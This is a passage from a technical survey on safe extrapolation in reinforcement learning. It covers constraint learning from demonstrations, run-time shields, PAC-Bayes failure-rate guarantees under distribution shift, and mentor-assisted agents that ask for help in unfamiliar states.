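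CoCoRL does not certify a policy at (4, 4), which may or may not be harmless. If the real limits are 4 grass cells to protect lawns and 4 pavement cells to protect pedestrians, (4, 4) is fine. If instead both surfaces drain the battery, and it can only handle 5 such cells in total, the rover will get stranded. The three operators satisfy both sets of limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some set of limits fits every demonstrator and excludes that policy, so no method can safely certify a policy outside the hull without a further assumption.

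Further assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy. CoCoRL does not certify (0, 0), a policy that avoids grass and pavement altogether. An engineer who knows that the limits only cap the use of the two surfaces could certify it, because it uses no more of either than (1, 1) does. Suppose instead that each operator maximised some weighted sum of the features within the limits, and was not indifferent between the three demonstrations. The operator at (1, 1) must then have wanted to avoid at least one surface, without favouring either, and so would have preferred (0, 0). That policy must therefore break some limit, such as a rule that the rover has to cross the lawn to reach the door. Even this assumption does not determine whether (4, 4) is safe.

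The proof is short because its assumptions do most of the work:

- Every demonstration must be safe. If a reckless operator contributes (10, 10), the hull stretches to include (4, 4) and much worse.
- The features must include everything that the limits depend on. If the operators also avoided noise at night and no feature records noise, a policy at (2, 2) could wake the whole street.
- The learner must know the average features accurately. In practice it estimates them from recorded runs, so a certified policy may exceed a limit slightly. Halving the permitted excess takes about four times as many runs.

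Certification also covers only limits on averages. The rover could average 2 grass cells per trip by crossing 20 on one trip in ten and none on the others, even if no operator ever crossed more than 4 on a trip.

### Tests of CoCoRL in grids and traffic

The certified set may be much smaller than the set of safe policies, so the best certified policy may perform worse than the best safe one. Lindner and colleagues call this shortfall regret. They prove that it tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal, and if their rewards are weighted sums of the features and come from the same distribution as the new task's reward. The number of demonstrations needed can rise steeply with the number of features.

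The first tests of CoCoRL used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and limits on how often the system could visit ten other cells. Each test was repeated with 100 random grids. CoCoRL stayed within the limits on the original goals, on new goals, and when the system's movements changed from partly random to fully predictable. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning all failed to learn safe policies, including one that knew the demonstrators' rewards.

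Choosing the best of the demonstrators' own policies worked as well as CoCoRL until the environment's dynamics changed. It then violated the constraints, because the same policy produces different features when its actions have different effects. CoCoRL instead looks for a policy whose features in the new environment fall inside the convex hull of the demonstrations' features. The one-line proof that such a policy is safe does not depend on the dynamics, so it still applies if the constraints stay the same.

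The driving test used a simulated junction where a car could turn left, turn right or go straight on. A computer program generated the demonstrations under four limits:

| Event | Maximum share of time steps |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 20% |
| Driving too close to another car | 20% |
| Colliding with another car | 5% |
| Leaving the road | 10% |

In one transfer test, the demonstrators only ever turned left or right, and the car then had to go straight on. In another, the other drivers were cautious during the demonstrations but aggressive afterwards. CoCoRL kept within the limits in both tests, and it also achieved high returns with about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the search sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stopped before the junction. Each result is an average over five runs.

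Policies from inverse reinforcement learning earned reasonable returns and usually avoided crashes, but they sped and drove too close to other cars. They broke the limits much more often on the new task, probably because the size of the learned penalty no longer suited the new reward. Policies from direct imitation could not go straight on, because no demonstration included it, and became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

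These are good results, but "safe" here permits collisions in up to 5 per cent of time steps, which would be unacceptable on a real road. The researchers also helped CoCoRL considerably by restricting it to four features, one for each unwanted event. The full list of nine included a feature for reaching the exit straight ahead, which no demonstrator did, so with all nine the hull would have excluded going straight on. By leaving out the direction of travel, the researchers assumed that a new direction was harmless in itself. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the full list requires more varied demonstrations.

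### Conditions for safety on unseen tasks

Kim and colleagues criticise CoCoRL for making a learner repeat what experts have done, which could leave it very poor at new tasks. The criticism is fair if the features record every visit to every state, because a certified policy must then divide its time between states exactly as some mixture of the demonstrators does. It is less fair for the driving test, where many different manoeuvres had the same four features.

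Their own method requires more information, because the learner must know the reward for each demonstrated task. It uses two competing programs. One searches for policies that earn a high reward within a proposed constraint, and the other searches for a constraint that the experts satisfy and those policies violate. If a policy earns more than the expert by walking through a wall, the second program can propose a constraint that forbids doing so.

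With demonstrations of only one task, this tends to forbid far too much. Many learning algorithms try every reachable state at least occasionally, so the second program does best by forbidding everything that the expert didn't do. Demonstrations of several tasks counteract this, because an expert doing one task often visits states that an expert doing another had no reason to visit.

Kim and colleagues give two conditions for a learned constraint to keep a system safe on tasks nobody has demonstrated. One is to identify the true constraint. For n states and k actions, this requires n × k different experts who are all optimal, who each give up some reward to stay within the limit, and none of whom behaves like a mixture of the others. A grid of 36 cells with four moves would require 144 experts. Even that many may not be enough, because potential shaping can disguise both costs and rewards.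 Kim and colleagues call the condition strong and consider exact identification unnecessary.

The other condition is statistical. Tasks must come independently from one fixed distribution, the true constraint must be among the candidates, and the experts must satisfy it on average. Every candidate must also leave at least one policy open. If T is the number of steps in a task, the number of demonstrated tasks must be of the order of

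(2T/ε)² × log(number of candidates/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned constraint then leads to policies that exceed the experts' cost by at most about 3εT and fall short of their reward by at most 2εT, on average over new tasks. A further error depends on how long the two programs have trained. For tasks of 50 steps and an ε of 0.1, the first factor is a million, and the permitted excess cost is 15, with each step costing at most 1. The theorem shows that more tasks help, but it offers little practical assurance.

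The experiments needed far fewer tasks. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through, but each step inside a wall incurred a cost of 1. The method recovered most of the walls from demonstrations of ten routes and matched the experts in reward and cost. A constraint learned from only one route included walls that did not exist, which would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them didn't work either. These tests used the demonstrated routes, so they do not directly measure safety on new ones.

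### Results on current benchmarks

More recent work shows that learning limits from people is still hard. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that trains a classifier to judge whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations, instead of trying to write out the constraints. The system earns the ordinary task reward in familiar states and receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones. For unfamiliar states, training also discourages estimates of future reward that exceed the estimate for the most similar demonstrated state. This encourages the system to return to familiar states after leaving them.

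The experiments compared SafeQIL with several other methods on four simulated robot tasks, using 40 human demonstrations of each task. One of the other methods, VICRL, estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. The table gives the average cost per episode, where lower is safer.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 0 |
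| Circling between boundaries | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | 0 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 0 |

On every task, SafeQIL incurred 30 to 93 per cent less cost than a standard learner that ignored constraints. But the human demonstrators incurred no cost on any task, and they earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four. VICRL was safer on three tasks, although it earned very low rewards on the last two. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's results across its three training runs was larger than their average.

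All these figures come from tasks that people had demonstrated. Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that the classifier may be unreliable in states far from the demonstrations, where a system in a novel situation would depend on it most.

### Checking actions while the system runs

A learned policy may break a limit even when its designers know exactly what the limit is. Run-time enforcement adds a separate program, often called a shield, that checks each action before the system takes it. The shield needs a model that lists every state each action could lead to. Engineers can build one as follows:

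1. Mark every forbidden state, such as every state in which the rover is in water.
2. Mark any other state in which every available action might lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.
4. While the system runs, allow an action only if all its possible results are unmarked. Otherwise, replace it with an action that passes this test.

The repetition lets the shield detect danger more than one move ahead. Suppose a muddy slope leads down to a flooded cell, and the rover may slide into the water whatever it does on the slope. A program that checked only the next move for water would let the rover onto the slope, because the slope isn't flooded. The shield also marks the slope as unsafe and stops the rover at the top.

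If the rover starts in an unmarked state, it will never enter the water, because every unmarked state has at least one permitted action and every permitted action leads to another unmarked state. This holds whatever the policy is, even if it pursues a proxy goal or chooses actions at random. That is an advantage over methods whose safety depends on what the system has learned.

The shield's guarantee depends on its model. If the engineers didn't know that mud is slippery, the shield will let the rover onto the slope. The sensors must also measure the state correctly, and the shield must be able to change any action before the rover takes it. A simple shield relies entirely on one model, unlike the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose. Shields also suit absolute rules better than limits on averages, because a single action rarely determines whether an average is too high.

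### Thin ice

The main objection to constraints is that people state them using concepts, which also have to extend to new situations. Suppose the rover's rule is "do not enter water", and it comes to a frozen pond. Driving onto the ice doesn't break the rule, because ice is not liquid water. But if the ice then gives way, the rover will break the rule and be unable to prevent it.

The constraint has splintered, as an objective can. On every map the engineer had in mind, "water" marked the places where the motor would get wet, but on the pond it doesn't. None of the methods above fixes this by itself. CoCoRL counts zero flooded cells on the ice, as it did in the demonstrations, and the shield finds no forbidden state unless its model includes the possibility that the ice breaks.

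The engineer could widen the rule to cover all forms of water, but that would keep the rover off snowy pavements and damp roads as well as the pond. A better rule might be "do not let water reach the motor", which covers ice, burst pipes and heavy rain. But this rule is much harder to check in advance, because the shield would have to predict how thick the ice is and how much weight it can bear. A rule about consequences expresses what the engineer means and is harder to get round by accident than a rule about visible things, but checking it requires a model good enough to predict those consequences.

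With a constraint on unfamiliarity, designers don't have to name the danger. If one of CoCoRL's features counts cells of unrecognised terrain, and the sensors put ice in that category, the rover will stay off the pond because no operator ever crossed such a cell. It will also stay off gravel or a new kind of paving. The constraint also depends on the sensors recognising that something is new, which Alice's robot failed to do with lava.

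### Missing goals and conflicting limits

Constraints don't give a system a goal, so a rover could satisfy every rule about water, grass and pavements by never leaving the depot. The goal has to come from elsewhere, and if it is wrong, the constraints prevent only the harms that somebody listed or that the demonstrations revealed.

A system that maximises reward will tend to use whatever the limits allow. If driving faster earns more reward, a car that may exceed the speed limit in 20 per cent of time steps has an incentive to use the full 20 per cent. A human driver under the same rule might treat the allowance as a margin for mistakes. Thresholds that are harmless for people who rarely approach them can therefore be too generous for a machine.

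New situations can also make constraints conflict. Suppose the rover must not enter water and must not block an emergency route. It is waiting beside a narrow bridge that ambulances use when the river rises around it. It can stay and be flooded, or move onto the bridge and block it. No available action respects both rules, so the constrained decision process has no solution, and it includes no basis for choosing which rule to break.

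Demonstrations of safe behaviour don't show which rule the operators would have given up in a conflict either, because if every operator kept all the rules, the rules were compatible in every recorded situation. If the engineer ranks the rules in advance, with ambulances above motors, the system would sacrifice the rover to avoid a ten-second delay on the bridge. To weigh the delay against the damage, the engineer has to specify how much each matters, which is part of the objective that the constraints were meant to make unnecessary.

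### Whether limits are easier to get right

Defenders of constraints can reply, with good support, that a few limits should still be easier to learn and verify than a whole objective. A learner can stay within a limit without knowing exactly where it lies. CoCoRL does not determine whether the rule about grass and pavement concerns lawns or batteries, but its certified policies are safe in either case. An error in an objective is harder to contain, because the system may pursue the outcomes that the objective overrates.

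Limits are also easier to agree on and to test. People who disagree about the best route mostly agree that a rover should not hit anyone, so a learner can combine their demonstrations. A log of the rover's movements shows whether it entered water, but judging whether it served the operator's interests as well as possible would require knowing those interests.

The reply is less convincing about limits that people have never put into words. The SafeQIL experiments used simple simulated robots and demonstrators who never broke a rule, yet the learners often did. CoCoRL did better on its own tests, helped by features that already represented the unwanted events. Learning a limit may seem easy largely because a person has already chosen what to measure.

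The number of limits a system needs also depends on what it can do. A delivery rover has a few obvious ways to cause serious harm, and its engineers can list most of them. An assistant that writes software, sends messages and spends money has far more, and a shield for it would need a model of how people and institutions respond. For either system, engineers can check every rule on their list and still have left out one that it needs.

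Constraints are therefore most useful against a disaster that engineers can name, detect and predict. The rule about water is useful because flooding ruins motors and a sensor can detect it. For the frozen pond, the engineer needs either a model of ice or a rover that can detect unfamiliar surfaces.

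## Safety as a bounded rate of failure

Under this definition, a policy extrapolates safely if, with a stated level of confidence, it fails in no more than a stated share of new environments. An environment is everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as the street map, the weather or the object the robot has to pick up. An engineer who cannot list every danger can still run the rover on many maps and count how often it fails. The engineer doesn't need to know what objective the rover has learned, because the definition depends only on how often it fails.

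### What a series of successful tests shows

Suppose environments come at random from a fixed distribution D, which determines how often each kind turns up. Let F(π) be the probability that policy π fails in a new environment from D. The safety claim is

P(F(π) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Computer scientists call a limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately correct" refers to the permitted failure rate ε, which the engineer calculates from test results. "Probably" refers to the confidence level 1 − δ, which allows for the chance that the tests were unrepresentative. Brown and Niekum's limit on policy loss has a similar form, but its probabilities come from a posterior over reward functions rather than from trials.

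The simplest case is a finished policy that passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, it would pass them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer rules out every p for which this probability is below δ, which leaves

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With 1,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the failure rate, ε, is about 0.3 per cent. The formula does not depend on how complicated the system is, so it is the same for a toy car and an airliner. But a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

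The calculation is wrong if the engineer uses the same tests to choose the policy. If 1,000 policies each fail half the time, about one of them will pass ten tests in a row by luck. An engineer who picks that one and applies the formula will conclude that it fails at most 26 per cent of the time.

### Training a policy with a guarantee

PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this sort of selection. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots, extending a conference paper from 2018. They treat each training environment as one data point, as if learning to run a robot were an ordinary prediction problem. The method has four steps:

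1. Choose a prior P₀, which gives a probability to each policy, before looking at any training environment.
2. Draw N training environments independently from D.
3. Run the policies in them and record the cost of each run, from 0 for success to 1 for failure.
4. Choose a new distribution P over policies that makes the right-hand side of the bound below as small as possible.

In use, the robot picks a policy at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of training environments,

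expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

The square root is the complexity term. It shrinks as N increases and grows as P moves away from the prior, which happens when training uses the data to single out particular policies. The bound still holds if the prior is poor, but it is looser.

Suppose 50 policies have equal prior probabilities and training selects one of them. The KL divergence is then log 50, or about 3.9. At 99 per cent confidence, the complexity term is about 0.24 with 100 training environments and 0.08 with 1,000. Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter version of the formula to calculate their published guarantees.

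One experiment used 50 policies for a simulated ground robot, which had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders using a distance sensor. Another trained a simulated robot arm to pick up household objects. A third trained policies in simulation and then tested them on a real drone. All the guarantees hold with 99 per cent confidence.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success |
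|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Ground robot | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Ground robot | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Grasping | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

For the ground robot, extra training environments hardly changed the success rate and mainly brought the guarantee closer to it. In the grasping task, the complexity term also improved performance, since a network trained without it succeeded on only about 78 per cent of new objects.

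The guarantee is an average over the policies in P as well as over environments. If a policy that always crashes had a probability of one tenth under P, it would add only 10 percentage points to the average crash rate, but a rover that drew that policy once and kept it would crash on every trip. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a single fixed policy may be preferable where safety is critical.

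The theorem also requires independent training environments, but each moment of one long run depends on the one before. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derived a bound for such data that accounts for how quickly the influence of earlier moments fades, in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*.

### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations can supply the prior. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, trained robots in two stages. In the first, a neural network learned to copy an expert's actions, taking a short list of random numbers, z, as an extra input. Different values of z make the robot do the task in different ways, such as grasping a mug at different points on its rim, so a distribution over z is also a distribution over policies.

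In the second stage, the robot tried these policies in a new set of training environments. The algorithm shifted the distribution towards values of z that worked well and left the rest of the network unchanged. The guarantee comes entirely from this stage, so it holds even if the expert was careless or worked in different surroundings. The robot learned how to grasp from the demonstrations, but a person had to define what counts as a good grasp by writing the cost function that scores each attempt.

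| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed | In simulation | On a real robot arm, three series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80.0%, 86.7%, 93.3% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80.0%, 80.0%, 80.0% |
| Crossing a furnished room | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | Not tried |

The second stage improved noticeably on copying alone, which lifted 83.3 per cent of new mugs in simulation. The mugs were less varied than their number suggests, because they were all resized versions of mugs from a collection of 50.

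In two of the three series with real boxes on the easy task, the arm's success rate was below the guaranteed rate. Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect images from the real camera and small differences between the simulated arm and the real one. Chance is another possible explanation, because each series had only 15 boxes. An arm with a true success rate of 88.8 per cent would succeed with 12 or fewer about 23 per cent of the time. The theorem did not cover real boxes, because all the training environments were simulated.

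### When the share of floods changes

The same limitation applies to the rover even without a simulator. Suppose it fails on every flooded map and on no others, and 1 in 10,000 maps in the test distribution is flooded. It will pass all of 1,000 tests about 90 per cent of the time. The engineer then correctly reports that it fails on at most 0.3 per cent of maps from that distribution.

In the rainy season, half the mapped areas flood, so the rover fails half the time. The bound on its failure rate held for a distribution that no longer applies. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses that the training average and the expected cost in a PAC-Bayes bound must refer to the same distribution.

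Running more tests of the same kind is inefficient, because the engineer would need about 30,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one flood. Testing floods separately is much better. If the rover passes 300 tests on flooded maps, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on floods is at most about 1 per cent. Together with a separate bound for dry maps, this limits the failure rate on any mixture of the two, since the overall rate cannot exceed the higher of the two rates. But this works only if the engineer knows that floods matter and the floods in testing resemble those in use.

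### Bounds that allow for a shift

A distributionally robust bound covers every deployment distribution D′ within a set distance of the training distribution D. Majumdar and colleagues measure the distance by KL divergence and assume that KL(D′‖D) ≤ B. They first calculate an ordinary upper bound c on the failure rate under D. They then look for the highest rate c′ that satisfies

c′ log(c′/c) + (1 − c′) log((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

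In the test, the obstacles were larger on average than in training, and B was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 per cent, and the robot achieved about 91.8 per cent. More data cannot close this gap completely, because the bound must hold for the worst distribution within the set distance.

The same calculation for the rover shows how quickly such a bound weakens. Starting from c = 0.3 per cent, a shift of 0.0819 could raise the failure rate to about 4.5 per cent. Going from one flood in 10,000 maps to one in two is a shift of about 3.9, even if nothing else about the maps changes. The robust bound for that shift is 77 per cent, which is valid because the rover fails half the time, but too high to justify deploying it. If the training distribution contained no floods, the KL divergence would be infinite and no bound of this kind would apply.

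Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use another measure, the Wasserstein distance. Roughly, it is the average amount by which one would have to alter environments from one distribution to turn it into the other. It can be finite even when the new environments never occurred in training, as long as they are similar to ones that did. For every distribution within a distance ρ,

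expected cost ≤ average training cost + L × ρ + complexity term,

where L is the most that the policy's cost can change per unit of change in the environment. Training against this bound favours policies that are less sensitive to their surroundings. Herceg and Antunes object that the earlier allowance for a shift is the same for every policy and so gives no such incentive.

They tested their bound on a simple simulated system that random disturbances push off course. When they shifted the average disturbance, the ordinary bound failed for every size of training set. The robust bound held, and the controller trained with it also had a lower cost. However, they had chosen a shift within the distance ρ that the bound covered, and an engineer preparing for next winter would have to guess ρ. The method also needs a finite L. If the rover's cost jumps from 0 to 1 the moment water reaches its motor,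 no finite L exists, because a tiny change in depth can cause the whole jump.

Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, combined a statistical bound with a worst-case calculation for a simulated car on a five-lane highway. For each manoeuvre they calculated a "funnel", a region that the car cannot leave under any disturbance up to a set strength. During training they counted a manoeuvre as failed if any part of its funnel touched another vehicle, even if the car itself would have missed that vehicle.

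| Training method | Bound on average cost | Cost without disturbance | Cost with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With funnels | 16.23% | 13.77% | 14.44% |
| Without funnels | 16.66% | 15.78% | 17.38% |

Without funnels, the disturbances pushed the cost above the bound. Funnels extend the bound to every disturbance up to the chosen strength, however often each one occurs, but the traffic still has to come from the training distribution.

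Changing the policy can itself cause a shift, because the new policy takes the robot into different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a safety threshold based on data from one policy is valid only for that policy, so it adds a margin after each update. To calculate the margin, the designer needs a limit on how much the update could worsen the safety score.

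### A learned reward with a small average error

A shift of this kind also occurs when a system optimises a reward it has learned from data. The bounds above take the cost function as given. If the system has learned it, accuracy on average does not guarantee a good policy. Fluri and colleagues (2024) found that a learned reward with low error on its data can still yield a policy with high regret.

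For example, suppose the rover's true reward is C, but the learned reward is A, which is exactly right about dirt and treats water as harmless. The data consist of 10,000 trips on the flooded map. The operator took the long route, through seven dirt cells, 9,999 times and the short route, through two flooded cells, once.

A is wrong by 49 points on two cells out of nearly 70,000, so its average error is about 0.0014 points per cell. But a rover that plans with A takes the short route every time, with a regret of 95 points against the best policy under C. The map is the same as in the data, but the error makes the two cells look attractive, so the rover moves to them from cells where the reward is accurate.

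A learned reward can also lead to poor performance on average, not just to rare errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the learner fits a reward as closely as possible to comparisons between steps. The optimal policy for this reward earns an average true reward of −1, although a positive average is achievable. The fitted reward matches the long-run value of each state instead of its immediate reward, so the policy pursues states that are useful only as a means to something else.

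The same question arises for language models. Developers often train them with a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score responses. They usually check its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two responses in the right order. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy alone can fail to predict whether optimising the score will stop improving the true objective. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

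A PAC bound on the learned reward's error would not help, because it would apply to the distribution the data came from and not to the situations the new policy steers towards. A PAC bound on how often the policy itself fails avoids this problem, but only if someone can recognise a failure without relying on the learned reward.

### Average rates and catastrophes

An average failure rate is a sensible measure when people can fix the failures. A company that knows its rovers get stuck on at most 12 per cent of trips can hire enough staff to rescue them. Research on evaluation still concentrates on averages. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), for example, seeks a confidence interval for a robot's average performance over one distribution of real environments.

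An average can hide how serious the failures are. If every failure has a cost of 1, a lost parcel counts as much as a dead pedestrian. A graded cost can also mislead. In the highway experiment, the cost was the share of ten manoeuvres the car had not completed when it crashed. A car that crashed on its tenth manoeuvre in every environment would have an average cost of only 10 per cent, well below the bound.

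Herceg and Antunes do not cap the cost, partly because a capped cost becomes insensitive to differences near the maximum. Their theorem assumes that very high costs are at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve of some width. This assumption is reasonable for small random pushes on a machine, but harder to defend for accidents, where the worst case may have thousands of times the cost of a typical one.

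The engineer could count only catastrophes as failures and bound their rate separately, but this would require a very large number of tests. The relevant measure for an irreparable error is the chance that it ever happens. A rover that passes 1,000 tests might still have a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, which would give it a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in its next 1,000 trips. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a million trips below 10 per cent, the rate per trip must be at most about one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 28 million trips without a catastrophe.

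Failures may also happen at the same time. Suppose a company has 1,000 rovers that each make one trip a day, with an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent. It could lose about one rover every day, or lose none for years and then all of them in one storm. The average is the same, but the company might survive only the first case. The engineer could account for this by treating each day of the fleet's work as one environment, and counting the day as a failure if the company loses too many rovers. A thousand independent tests, at one a day, would then take nearly three years.

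## Safety as asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Testing gives little protection against situations nobody thought to test, such as a first flood. Another approach is to have the rover call its operator when it meets something new. Under this approach, a system counts as extrapolating safely if it notices it is extrapolating and defers to a mentor, who shows it what to do. The rover doesn't need to know how bad flooded ground is, as long as it recognises that the street is unfamiliar and asks before driving in.

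### Heaven or Hell

A system that can learn only by trying things has no safe way to learn about irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to a state where it always earns a high reward, the other to a state where it always earns a low reward, and it can never leave either state. The agent can't tell which action is which before trying one.

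Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. Whatever probability the agent gives to each action, we can swap where the two actions lead, so in at least one version of the problem it enters Hell with probability at least 1/2. Over T steps, its expected loss in that version is at least (T − 1)/2 compared with an agent that knows which action leads to Heaven. No learning method can improve on this, because the agent can only learn where the actions lead by taking one, and it cannot undo that choice.

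Most theories of learning avoid the problem of irreversible errors by assuming that an agent can recover from any error, for example because someone resets it periodically. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation. By that measure, an agent that has made a disastrous error is performing optimally if all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues object that a car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They instead give the agent a mentor, who can show it a good action without the agent having to try the bad one.

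### Regret, requests and similar situations

Asking at every step would be safe but would defeat the purpose of an autonomous system. Plaut and colleagues therefore judge an agent by two quantities. One is its regret against the mentor:

regret = E[Σ r(s′ₜ, a′ₜ)] − E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here r is the reward, the sums run over T steps, sₜ and aₜ are the agent's states and actions, and s′ₜ and a′ₜ are those of the mentor acting alone from the same starting state. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor is in Heaven therefore loses reward on every later step. The other quantity is the expected number of steps on which the agent asks for help. Both should grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help tend to zero. The agent never observes its reward and learns only from the mentor's answers.

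To learn anything from an answer, the agent needs some link between one situation and another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation. Describe each state by n numbers, so that any two states s and s′ have a distance ‖s − s′‖. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) the probability that action a causes no catastrophe there. Then for some number L,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

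Both terms on the left concern the same state, s. The first uses the mentor's action in s, and the second uses the action the mentor would take in s′. If the two states are close, taking the s′ action in s adds little risk. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is probably also right for an otherwise similar spot of 3.1 millimetres.

This assumption is not enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than T, an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe can approach 100 per cent as T increases, even if the mentor never causes one. In the proof, each state is a number between 0 and 1. This range consists of many small sections, each with its own correct action, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

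Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks for help in 1,000 of them and guesses in the rest. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But over a million steps the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's policy therefore has to be simple enough to learn from a limited number of answers. An operator who drives through water up to a certain depth and goes round anything deeper has a simple policy, because driving through 5 centimetres also shows what the operator would do at 4. Formally, the policy must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The class of such depth rules has VC dimension 1. The states must also not be too concentrated on the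 hardest cases, unless the class meets a stricter limit.

### The distance test

The algorithm in the 2025 paper combines an ordinary learning method with a check for unfamiliarity. At each step:

1. The agent gives a weight to each candidate for the mentor's policy and uses these weights to propose an action.
2. It searches its record of earlier requests for the most similar state in which the mentor took that same action.
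3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or if there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to the record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. With a small fixed probability, it also checks the mentor's answer and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees.

Suppose the rover represents each street by its water depth and slope, one degree counts as much as one centimetre, and ε is 2. The rover's record has three answers from the operator, who drove on at 0 centimetres and 0 degrees, drove on at 3 centimetres and 1 degree, and went round at 12 centimetres and 0 degrees.

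| New street | Proposed action | Distance to nearest state with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm, 1° | Drive on | 1 | Drives on |
| 7 cm, 1° | Drive on | 4 | Asks |
| 11 cm, 1° | Drive on | 8 | Asks |
| 11 cm, 1° | Go round | 1.4 | Goes round |

In the third row, the rover has a record of a very similar street, but the operator went around that street, so it isn't a precedent for driving on.

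The test limits the harm from a wrong proposal. If the agent takes an action without asking, the mentor took the same action in some state at most ε away, so by local generalisation the added risk is at most L × ε. With L at 0.005 per centimetre, that would be one percentage point for the rover. The learning method limits how many wrong proposals there are, so the total added risk is at most

L × ε × (number of wrong proposals).

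The 2024 paper used this approach to show that the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe tends to zero as T grows. The designer chooses T in advance and sets a smaller ε for a longer run, so the result doesn't mean that the risk falls during a run. In the 2025 version, when two numbers describe each state, ε is 0.1 for a thousand steps and 0.01 for a million.

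### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent that avoids catastrophe could also earn a high reward. The 2025 paper answers this with a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The chain of reductions starts with the standard problem, in which a learner sees the correct action after every step. Over T steps, the number of mistakes known methods make grows only about as fast as log T. In the first reduction, the learner sees the correct action only on randomly chosen steps, k of them on average. It makes at most T/k times as many mistakes as the original method would make in k steps.

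The second reduction adds the distance test, which turns a limit on the number of mistakes into a limit on the total added risk of catastrophe.

The third keeps the same algorithm and shows that any method that guarantees a total added risk of at most R, whatever the catastrophe may be, also has a regret of at most (T + 1) × R. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's own states and the loss from having reached worse states. At each step, the agent is at most slightly more likely than the mentor to move somewhere bad. These differences add up to at most R over the run, and the loss from ending up somewhere bad is at most 1 per step for T steps.

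The main theorem follows from suitable choices of k and ε. Regret and requests both grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor in the regret and factors that depend on L, the complexity of the mentor's policy class and the spread of the states. The exponent is always below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of states, which meant that an agent could eventually ask about every one of them. Here the number can be infinite. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first proof that an agent can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in such an environment without resets.

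### How the cost grows with dimension

The exponent gets very close to 1 when many numbers describe each state. The table shows the share of steps with a request for help, ignoring constant factors and assuming that requests grow as fast as the theorem allows.

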